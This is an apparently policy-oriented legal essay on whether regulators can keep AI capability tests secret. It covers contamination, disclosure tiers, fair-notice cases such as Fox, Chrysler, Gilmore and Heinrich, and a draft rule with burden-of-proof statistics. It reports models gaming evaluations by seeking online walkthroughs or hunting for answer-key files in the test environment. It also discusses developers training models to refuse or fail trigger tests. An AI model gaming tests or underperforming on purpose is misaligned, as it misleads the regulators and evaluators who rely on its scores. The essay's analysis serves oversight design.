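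Contamination has also affected tests that the industry relied on. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from public code repositories. Developers routinely reported scores on it until OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended in February that they stop. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized the tasks. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's model did this for one task when given only its identification number.

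GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's hidden checks required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, but did not estimate how much this raised their scores.

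A model can also find the answers during the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, searched the logs of its own agent evaluations for cheating and found that models had looked up walkthroughs of capture-the-flag challenges (staged hacking exercises) online. It calls this "solution contamination". Cutting off internet access helps only if the model can't find the answers elsewhere. When Reflection, the company that makes Beam, ran one of the ABC-Bench tasks, its model searched the test environment for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers. It found nothing useful, but an answer key left there would have changed the result.

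Models often score worse on secret tests than on public ones, and contamination is only one possible cause. DeepSeek's report on its V4 model showed it competitive with leading US models across a range of benchmarks. CAISI, which had committed to its set of tests in advance, found weaker performance on some other benchmarks, including a held-out software test and a semi-private reasoning test. DeepSeek may have trained V4 on material resembling the public tests. It may also have reported the benchmarks on which V4 did best, or the secret tests may measure different skills.

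Keeping the items secret also doesn't prevent every kind of contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies contamination by the countermeasure it defeats. Strict secrecy keeps an item itself out of the training data, but it doesn't help if the item's author took the answer from a public document that the model has already learned, or if the item follows a pattern so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning. How much this matters depends on the capability the statute covers. Recalling an answer from a published paper makes the score misleading if the statute covers models that can solve new problems, but that recall is the capability in question if the statute covers models that can supply dangerous knowledge.

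### When the developer wants to fail

Nearly all of this research concerns tests on which developers want high scores, but they usually want low scores on a test that serves as a legal trigger. Accidental contamination then hurts the developer, because a harmless model may cross the threshold by reproducing memorized answers. A developer that deliberately used the test items would more likely lower the score, since it could train the model to refuse those questions or get them wrong while leaving the underlying knowledge intact.

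Refusals can change a score drastically. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with viruses of particular concern. On the questions it did answer, it scored higher than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint's 64.7%. Counting refusals as wrong answers would put Opus 4 below 10%, so it would exceed the invented statute's 20% threshold only if refusals were excluded. But the higher score may overstate its ability, because the few questions it answered may have been unusually easy. Ordinary safety training can produce such refusals, and nothing suggests that Anthropic trained the model on this test. However, a developer that knew the test items could target refusals far more precisely, without making the model less useful to paying customers.

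Keeping a test secret to prevent contamination protects the developer from an inflated score and the public from an artificially low one. A developer may therefore accept it more readily than secrecy on grounds of national security.

### Sorting the parts of a test

The most detailed attempt to sort test information by audience comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing the research question, the general method, high-level results and one example question, with dangerous details removed. Trusted experts and agencies may also see the full threat model (a detailed account of how the harm could happen) and the in-depth methods. A third tier, for information too risky to share even with trusted networks, contains private datasets and specific ways of exploiting a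 model.

The tiers deal almost entirely with hazard. Private datasets may go to "model developers, evaluators, or national security stakeholders" who need them for a decision. That is reasonable when a company tests its own model voluntarily, but if the result triggered a legal duty, it would give the test items to the party with the strongest reason to train on them. Reflection, for example, ran and scored the Virology Capabilities Test questions itself, which is fine in a voluntary safety report. A regulator could not base a legal duty on the same arrangement without some assurance that nobody had used the questions in training.

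The table adapts the tiers to a mandatory test and adds contamination.

| Part of the test | Who must not see it | Why | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability definition | Nobody, in general terms; the public, for a step-by-step route to harm | Hazard | Until defences close that route |
| Task types | Nobody, unless a task suggests an unpublished method; then the public | Hazard | Until the method is widely known |
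| Harmless items | The developer, its training data and anyone who might post them | Contamination | Until the regulator retires them |
| Hazardous items | The public and the developer's training staff | Hazard and contamination | From training staff, until retirement; from the public, while the content is dangerous |
| Answer keys | Everyone excluded from the items, and the model during the test | Contamination; also hazard if the answer contains the know-how | As for the items |
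| Prompting method | The developer before the test, for exact prompts; the public, for working jailbreaks | Contamination; hazard | Until the test ends; until the developer fixes the weakness |
| Threshold | Nobody, if it is a score | Neither | No period of secrecy |
| Model's result | The public, for details that would help someone misuse the model | Hazard | Until the developer fixes the weakness |

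The answer to a test question can be more dangerous than the question itself. Asking why a virus culture has failed reveals little, but a good answer contains the practical know-how an attacker lacks, so a regulator might release the question after the test and keep the answer secret. It can release both for harmless items, but it then needs a way to replace them, which a later section discusses. In the invented case, showing the developer all 200 items would use up a fifth of the bank in a single dispute.

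A developer that knows the exact prompts before testing can train its model to recognise the test, but it needs to see them afterwards to dispute how testers elicited the model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum notes that experts disagree about publishing these prompting techniques, but that disagreement is about disclosure to the public and is not a reason to hide from a developer what testers did to its own model. For specific vulnerabilities, the forum suggests wider disclosure once the developer has fixed the problem or after a set period, such as 12 months.

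The developer doesn't appear in the row for results because neither ground for secrecy applies to telling it how its own model performed. Learning the results hardly makes it easier for the developer to misuse a weakness in its own product, and the developer is best able to fix that weakness.

Test items that are both hazardous and vulnerable to contamination are the hardest to show to anyone on the developer's side. An employee who sees them must be vetted because the material is dangerous, and must also be separated from colleagues who train models because she might pass them hints. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, sets similar conditions for researchers, who must agree not to redistribute restricted material or use it to enhance a model's capabilities.

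### Whether a published threshold helps attackers

If the table is right, classifying the 2026 cyber threshold would need a special justification. The best argument for secrecy is that the threshold might describe an achievement, such as breaking into a certain type of network unaided within a day, rather than just give a number. Publishing that would show a hostile state what American officials think their defences can't withstand. Bostrom's related point about attention hazard is that the better defenders focus their discussions on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. A thief would also know from the published threshold the least that any model labelled "covered" could do, and therefore which models were worth stealing.

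These concerns are valid for a detailed threshold, but they don't apply to a bare score like the invented statute's 20%. An attacker choosing a model would learn much more from scores that are already public than from a government's cut-off. Reflection has published the scores of 13 downloadable models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which range from 48.3% to 61%, next to a reference score of 31% for human experts. Secrecy can also attract interest. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable, and mentions a dull memoir by a former British spy that became a bestseller after the government tried to ban it.

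A remaining worry is that developers who know the threshold will engineer a score just below it. If a developer does this by removing dangerous knowledge from its model, the statute has worked. If it does this by training the model to refuse test questions, the problem is the scoring rule or the security of the questions, and keeping the threshold secret is a poor way to fix either.

Developers can use a published threshold to judge how much caution they need, but secret items also make it hard to aim just under it. In the invented case, a developer wanting to be about 95% sure of scoring below 20% on a fresh sample of 200 items would need a true success rate of roughly 15% or lower to allow for chance variation alone. It would also have to estimate that rate from items it had written itself, so a cautious developer would leave a wider margin.

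On balance, a regulator should publish a numerical threshold. If a threshold describes a capability instead, the regulator could publish the general standard and withhold particular details if it can explain the danger of publishing each one. According to Campus Technology, five Democratic senators suggested a similar division in August 2026 when they asked the administration for a public framework and unclassified answers to their questions, with a classified annex if necessary.

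### The cost of hiding too much

Even carefully built tests contain many errors, and people can't find those errors without seeing the test items. Three experts reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI had selected tasks likely to be faulty, so that rate doesn't apply to all 500, but the flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the full set.

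OpenAI then recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which another company had created. OpenAI, whose own models took the test, later audited its 731 public tasks too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken and retracts the recommendation.

Most of the errors made the benchmark too hard, which in a capability test would let dangerous models pass unnoticed. Others made it too easy because the checks accepted incomplete solutions. Human reviewers flagged 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks for this second problem, and an automated review flagged 4.1%. At those rates, a sample of 200 items would contain between 8 and 19 faulty ones. A model would not necessarily benefit from all of them, but seven wrongly credited answers were enough to decide the invented case.

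Some faults are minor formatting problems. The instructions for the Virology Capabilities Test and two related tests asked models to write "ANSWER:" followed by a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the scoring software treated their answers as missing. Reflection's staff noticed and corrected this, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. A regulator could publish instructions like these without revealing any of the questions.

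Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the errors. SWE-bench Verified had been public for about 18 months before OpenAI announced its findings, and both audits required a lot of paid expert time. A few specialists with full access might find more errors than a large public that isn't looking for them. That is a good reason to have experts review hazardous items, but not to hide harmless methods or old items from everyone else.

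Outsiders can also improve a test without seeing its most dangerous contents. Liu and colleagues reported that they required their human experts to write code for tasks that biologists would normally do with a dedicated design tool. The human scores may therefore be too low. A regulator that used such scores to set an "expert level" threshold would set it too low and cover too many models. A critic could spot this problem from a description of the human study alone.

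With too little disclosure, readers can't tell what a test measures. The report on Claude Opus 4 covered a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge but gave no example question. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that readers could not tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or something harder. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks were the only biological tests in use whose reported results outsiders could clearly interpret, largely because they usually came with example questions.

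Withholding old and easy items may also protect little of value. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that in an ageing, partly contaminated test, most of the information useful to regulators comes from a few difficult items that have not leaked. A regulator should keep those items secret but could release the rest, if they are harmless, with little loss of measurement value. Outside scientists would then have real questions to criticise.

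## How much of a standard the law requires to be knowable

A regulator with a good reason to hide part of a test can still lose in court, because judges are reluctant to let the state penalise people under a rule they had no way of knowing. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the classic case for publishing laws in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He describes an inept king, Rex, who writes a code, keeps it as a state secret and decides cases by it. His subjects resent being judged by rules they cannot learn beforehand. Fuller lists secrecy among eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all.

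Fuller accepted that few people read statutes. But if even one person in a hundred looks up the rules of their trade, he argued, that person is entitled to find them, and nobody can tell in advance who it will be. Many others comply by copying someone better informed. Publication also allows outsiders to criticise a law and to notice when officials disregard it. A regulator that supervised only a handful of AI developers could tell each of them the standard in private, but outside critics would still not know it.

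### Rules for the public and rules for officials

The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen's *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) complicates the demand that law be public. A conduct rule tells the public how to behave, while a decision rule tells officials how to judge what people have done. Dan-Cohen imagines the public and the officials living in separate soundproof rooms. Lawmakers could then tell the public that threats never excuse a crime, and tell judges to excuse anyone who gave in to a threat that an ordinary person could not have resisted. People would try harder to resist threats, and judges could still be merciful. In reality, people can find out about a decision rule and may change their conduct because of it.

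The secret rule in that example is more lenient than the public one, so a defendant who discovers it has little to complain about. A developer whose model crosses a secret threshold, however, finds that it faces a burden. A regulator can therefore rely on Dan-Cohen's distinction only if the test guides officials without changing what developers have to do.

Some secret rules help decide whom the government investigates without changing what the law requires. The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns with a secret formula and uses the scores to help choose which ones to audit. The tax code expressly lets it withhold its standards for selecting returns. A high score makes an audit more likely but doesn't increase the tax owed, which depends on published law. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (2006), written for an airport-security case discussed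 below, similarly argues that people have a right to know that drug trafficking is a crime, but not to see the profile police use to spot traffickers. The brief cites *Hawkes v. IRS* (1972), which allowed an agency to withhold material when the sole effect of disclosure would be to help violators escape detection.

A secret capability test would be comparable to secret criteria for selecting tax audits if a high score only prompted inspectors to examine a model, whose legal status they then decided under a published standard. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, recommends treating any trigger as an administrative screen of this kind, alongside further evaluations and other evidence. But inspection can also be onerous. A taxpayer can carry on with business during an audit, whereas a developer that must hold back a new model for 30 days while officials examine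 it already has a legal duty because of the secret score.

The hypothetical biology statute goes further, because the regulator's secret test determines whether a developer has any duties at all. Publishing the 20% threshold would help some developers evade the statute but help others prepare to obey it, so the reasoning in *Hawkes* would not justify keeping the threshold secret.

### When a rule is too vague

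American courts set aside penalties under rules that are too vague to follow. The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012) gives two reasons. People need to know what a rule requires so they can act accordingly, and officials need enough guidance to avoid enforcing it arbitrarily.

The dispute arose because the commission, which polices indecency on American television and radio, had changed its policy. Its 2001 guidance treated the brevity of offensive material as a factor in the broadcaster's favour. In 2004 the commission announced that a single expletive could be indecent, and it then applied the new policy to programmes that Fox and ABC had broadcast in 2002 and 2003. It fined ABC and its affiliates nearly $1.24 million for seven seconds of nudity, although it had earlier cleared another programme with 30 seconds of nudity, which it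 called "very brief". The Court set the orders aside because neither broadcaster had notice of the new policy when it aired the programmes.

According to the opinion, a rule is vague when it is "unclear as to what fact must be proved", not merely because officials may find an incriminating fact hard to prove. Under the invented statute, that fact is the model's success rate on a defined class of tasks. The rate is difficult to measure, as the 17% to 29% interval showed, but everyone knows what the regulator is trying to measure. If the statute instead covered any model that reached a classified threshold on a classified benchmark, nobody outside the government would know what had to be proved.

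This reasoning favours keeping the test items secret rather than the threshold, but only if the statute defines the class of tasks independently of the item bank. If "biology tasks" means whatever the regulator has put in its bank, a developer can't identify the relevant fact without seeing the bank, even though the 20% threshold is public.

A secret rule may better address the second concern, arbitrary enforcement, because officials who apply fixed questions and a fixed cut-off have less room for favouritism than officials who apply a published phrase such as "state-of-the-art". However, the Supreme Court treats the two concerns as distinct, so giving officials precise instructions doesn't make up for not telling the public. Outsiders also can't confirm that a secret rule is precise.

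The commission had not fined Fox, and it promised not to hold the broadcasts against the company later. The Court did not find this sufficient, because the commission still had statutory power to consider past offences when setting a future fine, and its findings could harm Fox's reputation with viewers and advertisers. A developer could make a similar argument if a regulator labelled its model dangerous without penalising it, at least where the label could count against the developer later.

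A regulator can lose a penalty for lack of fair notice even when a court accepts its reading of the rule. In *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1995), the company had drained toxic PCBs from old electrical transformers, flushed the transformers with solvent and distilled the dirty solvent to reuse most of it. The agency decided that its rules did not allow the distillation and fined the company $25,000. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the agency's reading as permissible but threw out the penalty, because a company acting in good faith could not have identified that reading with "ascertainable certainty". The agency's own staff had disagreed about what the rules meant. By the same logic, evidence that a secret scoring method is scientifically sound would not answer a developer's complaint that it had no way to anticipate the method.

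### The crash-test dummy

Two disputes over car safety come closest to a challenge to a capability test. In both, Chrysler won on its argument that the government had not specified its test well enough.

The first concerned Safety Standard 208, which would have required cars built after August 1975 to protect people who took no action to protect themselves, which in practice meant airbags. Testers would crash a car into a barrier at 30 miles per hour, and instruments inside a dummy would measure whether the forces exceeded the injury limits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) defined the dummy by referring to a document from the Society of Automotive Engineers.

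The Sixth Circuit explained in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972) that a dummy could meet this specification with a very stiff neck, a very flexible one or anything in between, and that the neck affected the forces on the head. The specifications for the chest and head were also loose. Two laboratories could each build a compliant dummy, crash identical cars and get different results. The engineers' subcommittee said their document was meant for research and could serve only as a guide. NHTSA admitted that the specification was incomplete but considered it the best available.

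The statute required safety standards to be "stated in objective terms". The court took this to mean that a test must give identical results under identical conditions, that a rational procedure must be able to demonstrate compliance decisively, and that instrument readings rather than human opinions must decide the matter. It struck down the dummy specification and told NHTSA to delay the airbag requirement until a reasonable time after issuing a better specification. The court thought the government could require manufacturers to invent a new safety device, but not the means of testing it as well.

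NHTSA had offered not to use a failing result against a manufacturer if the manufacturer's own properly conducted test showed compliance and NHTSA concluded that differences between the dummies had caused the failure. The Sixth Circuit called this assurance "illusory" because NHTSA would be making the judgments itself. An AI regulator might make a similar promise, such as to disregard a high score that it decides was caused by unusual prompting. The developer would then depend on how the regulator judged its own test.

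The published dummy specification was incomplete because it left out the neck. A secret capability test may have a complete specification that developers cannot see. Within the agency, such a test could meet much of the court's definition of objectivity, particularly if a program graded the answers, as in ABC-Bench's DNA-assembly task. But the court cared about objectivity because, without it, a manufacturer has no assurance that the government's test will reproduce the manufacturer's own results. A developer that cannot see the specification has no more assurance than a manufacturer with an incomplete one.

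Judge William Miller dissented on this issue. He thought that the "standard" was the set of injury limits and that the dummy was only a way of checking compliance, which NHTSA or the industry could refine later. He took "objective" to mean measurable. On this view, a statute that published a 20% threshold might be objective enough even if nobody had yet settled how to run the test. The majority replied that the injury limits and the test procedure together made up the standard. The majority's argument seems stronger for capability tests, because a 20% success rate, unlike a limit on the deceleration of a human chest, means nothing until someone specifies what kinds of task the model attempted and under what conditions.

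The Sixth Circuit majority expressly put aside, without deciding, the complaint that the dummy predicted human injuries poorly. *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, a later case about passive restraints, therefore overstates the 1972 ruling when it describes the court as finding that the dummies failed to replicate several human characteristics. The 1972 ruling is authority for requiring a repeatable test, but a developer that thinks a biology benchmark is a bad proxy for real danger would need other authority.

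The decision also rests on the wording of one statute. The court did not decide the manufacturers' constitutional claim that the standard was too vague. Developers could rely on the case directly only if an AI law contained similar language about objective criteria, though they could cite it as persuasive authority anywhere. A strict reading of that language would be a problem even for well-run AI tests, because the same model can answer the same question differently when asked again. A legislature that borrowed the word "objective" would need to allow for that variation, perhaps by stating how closely repeated tests must agree.

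### The seat-belt recall

The second dispute did raise a constitutional question. Safety Standard 210 requires a car's seat belt anchors to withstand a pull that rises to 3,000 pounds over thirty seconds and stays there for ten more. Testers apply the force through a metal block shaped roughly like a human pelvis. The standard did not specify where on the seat to put the block.

According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998), Chrysler tested its 1995 Cirrus and Stratus designs with the block against the seat back, and they passed. NHTSA's contractor put the block further forward, and an anchorage failed after about 24 seconds, at 2,829 pounds. Chrysler repeated the test with the block forward and got a similar result. It refused to recall about 91,000 cars, arguing that it had passed a test the standard allowed. It did not dispute the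 measurement.

NHTSA relied on a 1991 notice, which said that if a standard leaves a test condition open, manufacturers should presume that a car must pass under all such conditions. The agency took the range of positions, from 2 to 6.5 inches in front of the seat back, from a different safety standard. The court held that the notice was far too general to direct Chrysler to that standard. NHTSA's own diagram showed the block against the seat back, and NHTSA had tested cars that way. Chrysler could have satisfied the agency only through "extraordinary intuition or with the aid of a psychic".

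NHTSA also argued that it owed no notice because a recall is not a punishment. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because a recall is expensive and takes a company's property just as a fine does. It saw no real difference between "violating" a rule and "not complying" with one. A government could similarly describe a duty to add safeguards to an AI system or delay its release as a protective measure rather than a penalty, but after *Chrysler*, that description alone would probably not excuse it from giving notice.

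In a capability test, the equivalent of the block's position is elicitation, and changes in elicitation raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one cyber benchmark from 5% to 71%. If a statute specified a percentage but no test set-up, a developer that tested its model with ordinary prompting would face the same problem as Chrysler if the regulator then used a much stronger agent. The scoring of refusals raises the same problem, because it can determine whether a cautious model falls above or below the threshold.

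A regulator could still require a model to stay below the threshold under any prompting and tools that a skilled user could assemble within a stated budget, rather than only in one lenient set-up. It would need to say so clearly beforehand, and NHTSA's experience suggests that the regulator's published examples should match how it tests. If it released a demonstration allowing one attempt per question and then allowed ten in the actual test, the demonstration would be the developer's best evidence that it lacked fair notice.

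The court confined its holding in *Chrysler* to cases with no safety defect at issue, and NHTSA had claimed only that the cars failed the standard, not that they were unsafe. Legislators could give an AI regulator a separate power to order restrictions on a model once it is proven to be dangerous. A developer could not easily use *Chrysler* to defeat such an order on the ground that the regulator had not published a test set-up.

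These cases also do not depend on the developer having an existing right to sell its product, so they could matter even under a scheme that requires approval before release, where the developer might seem to have little to lose. Mark and Scher advise regulators to spell out what entitlement a developer has to develop a model and when it begins. But the court in *Chrysler* relied on *Satellite Broadcasting v. FCC* (1987), in which a company won although it did not yet have a licence. The government had dismissed its applications because the company had filed them at the wrong office under an unclear rule.

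### Serving the rule on the companies it binds

If publication is dangerous, a regulator might give the rule only to the developers it affects. Federal law seems to allow this. Section 552(a)(1) of title 5, part of the Freedom of Information Act, requires agencies to publish generally applicable policies, interpretations and substantive rules in the Federal Register. If an agency doesn't publish such a rule, it may use the rule against a person only to the extent that the person has "actual and timely notice of the terms thereof".

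Both adjectives and the word "terms" impose conditions. A letter telling a developer that its model is covered would give notice of a result but not of the terms that produced it. A confidential document containing the definition of the capability, the threshold and the test set-up would do better, provided the developer received it in time to act on it. For a model that takes months to train, "timely" might well mean before training. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic would have been a poor example to follow, because it disclosed no standard.

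Private service also requires the regulator to find everyone it wants to bind. A start-up that crossed the threshold without receiving the document could argue under section 552 that the rule did not apply to it. This may not worry a regulator while only a few large companies can build such models, but it would become a serious gap as costs fell. Closing the gap by sending the document to more companies would bring it closer to publication.

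Section 552 may not apply to a classified rule at all, because the act's exemption for properly classified material covers the whole section, including the duty to publish. A developer facing a classified threshold would therefore have to contest the classification or rely on the Constitution, where the statute's language on actual notice of a rule's terms does not apply.

The closest constitutional precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006). On July 4, 2002, John Gilmore tried to fly to Washington from Oakland and then from San Francisco without showing identification. One airline employee thought the identification rule came from the aviation regulator, another said it was the airline's policy, and a third said the government issued it in security directives he was not allowed to see. Staff also told him he could fly without identification if he accepted a more thorough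 search. He refused to show identification or accept the search, went home and sued.

Another federal appeals court held that Gilmore had received enough notice even though he never saw the text of the directive. Staff had told him what he had to do to board, and a sign at the United counter told passengers to present identification. The judges read the directive in private and found that it gave security staff clear instructions. They also distinguished the vagueness cases because the policy carried no criminal penalty and only prevented people from boarding.

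*Gilmore* is good authority for giving people the substance of a secret rule instead of its wording, but it is much less clear that it would support a secret capability threshold. A passenger can follow the identification rule as soon as someone explains it, by showing a card or opening a bag. If a regulator says only "your model is covered", the developer still doesn't know how to build one that isn't. To explain that, the regulator would have to say something like "a model must not succeed on 20% of these tasks", which reveals the threshold it wanted to hide.

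The ruling's distinction between penal and other rules is also harder to defend now. The Supreme Court said in 2012 that laws regulating "persons or entities" must give fair notice of what they forbid or require, without limiting the principle to criminal laws, and the D.C. Circuit had already applied that principle to a recall. Disagreement among officials helped General Electric, but inconsistent advice from airline staff did not help Gilmore, possibly because staff gave him the correct options before he left, while General Electric learned the agency's position after distilling the solvent.

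When Gilmore asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, the Department of Justice argued that oral notice satisfies due process, citing *Goss v. Lopez* and *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank*. Those cases concern notice of an accusation or a pending lawsuit, and they do not establish that an official can state a rule aloud while withholding its text. The department's stronger argument was that Gilmore knew of the requirement before he reached the airport, since he was traveling to protest it. The department also described the identification rule as a mere detection technique, which is hard to accept because passengers had to obey it to fly. The Court declined to hear the case without endorsing either side.

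Gilmore dropped his claim under the Freedom of Information Act early in the litigation, so the courts never decided whether an oral summary counts as notice of a rule's "terms" under section 552.

### An unpublished list in Europe

The European Court of Justice considered similar facts in *Heinrich* (case C-345/06, 2009) and reached a different result. In September 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich because he had tennis racquets in his cabin baggage. He boarded with them anyway, and staff ordered him off the aircraft. An EU regulation banned certain articles from cabins but listed them in an annex that the European Commission had never published in the Official Journal, the EU's equivalent of the Federal Register.

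The court held that the unpublished annex could not impose obligations on individuals, because people must be able to find out their rights and duties from an official text. Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston had advised the court to go further and treat the regulation as though it had never existed, but the judges limited their ruling to the annex.

Heinrich, like Gilmore, learned at the airport what the staff would not allow. That was enough notice in the United States, but EU law has no general exception for actual notice. In *Skoma-Lux* (2007), the EU court that decided Heinrich's case had already refused to let Czech customs authorities enforce an EU regulation that had not yet been officially published in Czech, even if the importer could have learned of it by other means. A European regulator that privately circulated a secret threshold among AI developers would face the same objection.

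The regulator could still address an individual decision to a named company, because EU treaties allow such decisions to take effect when the company receives them. That would let the regulator keep the details of one model's assessment out of the Official Journal. But a decision that applied an unpublished general rule would not make that rule valid.

Current EU aviation law publishes the list of articles that passengers may not carry but keeps the detailed screening instructions in a confidential decision addressed to the member states. This division resembles the one Dan-Cohen describes. A similar division for capability tests would favour publishing the threshold and keeping the test items secret, although a developer has more reason than a passenger to care exactly how the screening works.

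### Which parts of a test a developer must be able to know

The case for disclosing the threshold is the strongest. Under *Fox*, a rule must make clear what fact the government has to prove, and a percentage without a known cut-off does not. *Heinrich* would require publication if the threshold were part of a general rule. American law might let the government tell each developer the threshold in confidence, but withholding it from developers altogether would be hard to reconcile with any of these cases except *Gilmore*, read generously. Security agencies have worked with public thresholds before. De Mooy notes that US export controls have for decades stated the encryption key lengths and computer performance that trigger them, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

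The definition of the capability must be detailed enough for a competent developer to write comparable tasks. Some detailed definitions might reveal a dangerous method, and US and EU law probably differ again on how to handle them. A US regulator could try serving the sensitive details privately. An EU regulator would have to state the binding rule publicly, without those details.

The two *Chrysler* cases are the strongest argument for disclosing the main test conditions, including the number of attempts, the tools, the effort put into prompting and the treatment of refusals. A regulator need not reveal the exact prompts if it describes their type and strength well enough for the developer to run a comparable test. The argument for disclosure also applies to the scoring rule. It is less certain whether the law allows grading by human experts. The Sixth Circuit would have rejected it under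 the 1966 car safety law, but the constitutional cases do not forbid a legal standard that relies on expert judgment.

No court in these cases required a government to show anyone the test questions beforehand. Under *Fox*, a rule can stand even if a fact is hard to prove, as long as it is clear which fact must be proved, and a developer that can write its own equivalent questions can find out roughly where it stands. It is uncertain whether a public description is enough to make the questions equivalent. If a model's true success rate were near 20%, two tests of it, each with 200 fresh questions, would differ by four percentage points or more about a third of the time through chance alone. But if teams working from the same description repeatedly produced gaps of 15 points, the questions rather than the description would be defining the standard, and the argument for keeping them secret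 would be much weaker.

The cases also leave the timing of notice unsettled. A regulator could announce that a model is covered and impose duties only from that day. It would then have an answer to *Fox* and *General Electric*, where officials condemned what the companies had already done. The recall in *Chrysler* also imposed a duty only for the future, but the cars already existed and were expensive to fix. Developers would say the same about a trained model. Their argument would be good if the new duty required costly retraining or kept the model off the market, and much weaker if it only required them to report future incidents.

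## Writing a public standard around a secret test

The court decisions favour a rule that hides the test items and publishes nearly everything else. The published parts have to be exact enough for a developer to build its own version of the test and get roughly the regulator's result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to designing AI tests, advises evaluators to agree on thresholds during the design phase rather than debate them after the results are in. A regulator has more reason than a company to follow this advice, because it would have to settle anything the standard left open during a dispute with a developer that already knows its score.

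### What to publish

A developer would learn almost nothing from a capability definition like "biology tasks relevant to weapons". A more specific definition, such as "working out from a laboratory record why a standard cell culture has failed, as reliably as a graduate student with two years' experience", would let the developer write comparable tasks and wouldn't reveal a dangerous method. In the guide's cybersecurity example, the threshold is the ability to write code that, 10% of the time, spreads through a network and does damage such as wiping a server. This covers the skill, the outcome and the rate, but a developer would still want to know how well defended the network is.

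Most definitions have to describe a proxy as well as a danger. Barnett and Thiergart want developers who rely on proxies to publish and justify their assumptions so that outside experts can review them, unless publication would alert attackers to a new way to cause harm. They are writing about developers who argue that a model is safe, but it seems fair to ask the same of a regulator that argues a model is dangerous.

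The mix of task types alone can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20%, and a model succeeds on 10% of troubleshooting tasks, 20% of experimental-design tasks and 40% of data-analysis tasks. If troubleshooting makes up 40% of the test and the other two types 30% each, the model's expected score is 22%. If troubleshooting makes up 60% and the others 20% each, its expected score is 18%. A developer that knew everything except these proportions could not tell whether its model was above or below the threshold.

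Sample items help only if they resemble the secret ones. A regulator may well prefer to release its easiest items, and developers who practise on those will overestimate their models' scores on the secret test. The regulator could correct for this by publishing the scores of a few well-known models on both the sample and secret items. If those models averaged 31% on the samples and 22% on the secret items, a developer would know to expect a lower score on the secret test than on the samples.

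The *Chrysler* cases show what can happen when a regulator leaves test conditions unspecified, so the rule should state the tools, the number of attempts and how much effort testers may put into prompting. It should also cover refusals. Barnett and Thiergart note that testers may need a version of the model without safety training, even if the public can only use the finished product. Requiring developers to supply that version removes most of the benefit of training a model to refuse test questions.

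The operative part of the rule in the invented case might read:

> (1) This rule covers any model whose true success rate is 20% or more on the tasks described in Schedule A, in the proportions given there. (2) The regulator tests a model on 200 items drawn at random, within each task type, from a secret bank. Schedule B contains 40 retired items, with the scores of three public models on those items and on the secret bank. (3) The model has one attempt at each item, with the software in Schedule C, no internet access and up to $20 of computing. Testers may spend up to 80 hours beforehand adapting prompts and tools. (4) An item counts as a success if two graders independently find the answer complete. If the model refuses, testers repeat the item on a version without refusal training, which the developer must supply. (5) The regulator bears the burden of proof and meets it if the model succeeds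 on 50 or more items.

If the 20% includes a safety margin, the regulator should disclose that too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes companies setting their pass conditions short of the dangerous capability, with the gap measured in computing power or months of progress. Officials who forget that the threshold already includes a margin might add another when interpreting a borderline score.

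The regulator should also publish how often its graders make mistakes, which it can estimate by regrading a random sample of answers. If 5% of credited successes were wrong, a score of 46 should have been about 44. The draft rule's last clause deals with another kind of error, which comes from chance in which items the regulator draws.

### The burden of proof and the score of 46

The model in the invented case succeeded on 46 of 200 items. To see how strong that evidence is, suppose that its true success rate is exactly 20% and that the items are independent. The probability of exactly *k* successes is then C(200, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(200 − *k*), where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 200. The average score is 40. The probability of scoring 50 or more is 4.9%, and the probability of scoring 49 or more is 6.9%. So 50 is the lowest score that shows at 95% confidence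 that the true rate is above the 20% threshold.

At the other end, a model at 20% would score 30 or lower 4.3% of the time, and 31 or lower 6.3% of the time. A developer therefore needs a score of 30 or lower to show, at the same confidence, that its model is below the threshold. Developers often skip this second calculation. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the absence of a capability as a claim to prove with this kind of statistical test, and find that several widely cited claims of absence rested on too few trials.

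A score of 46, like any score from 31 to 49, proves neither side's case. When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines who loses. The table compares three possible rules and shows the chance that each would cover a model whose true rate is 15%, just under 20%, or 25%.

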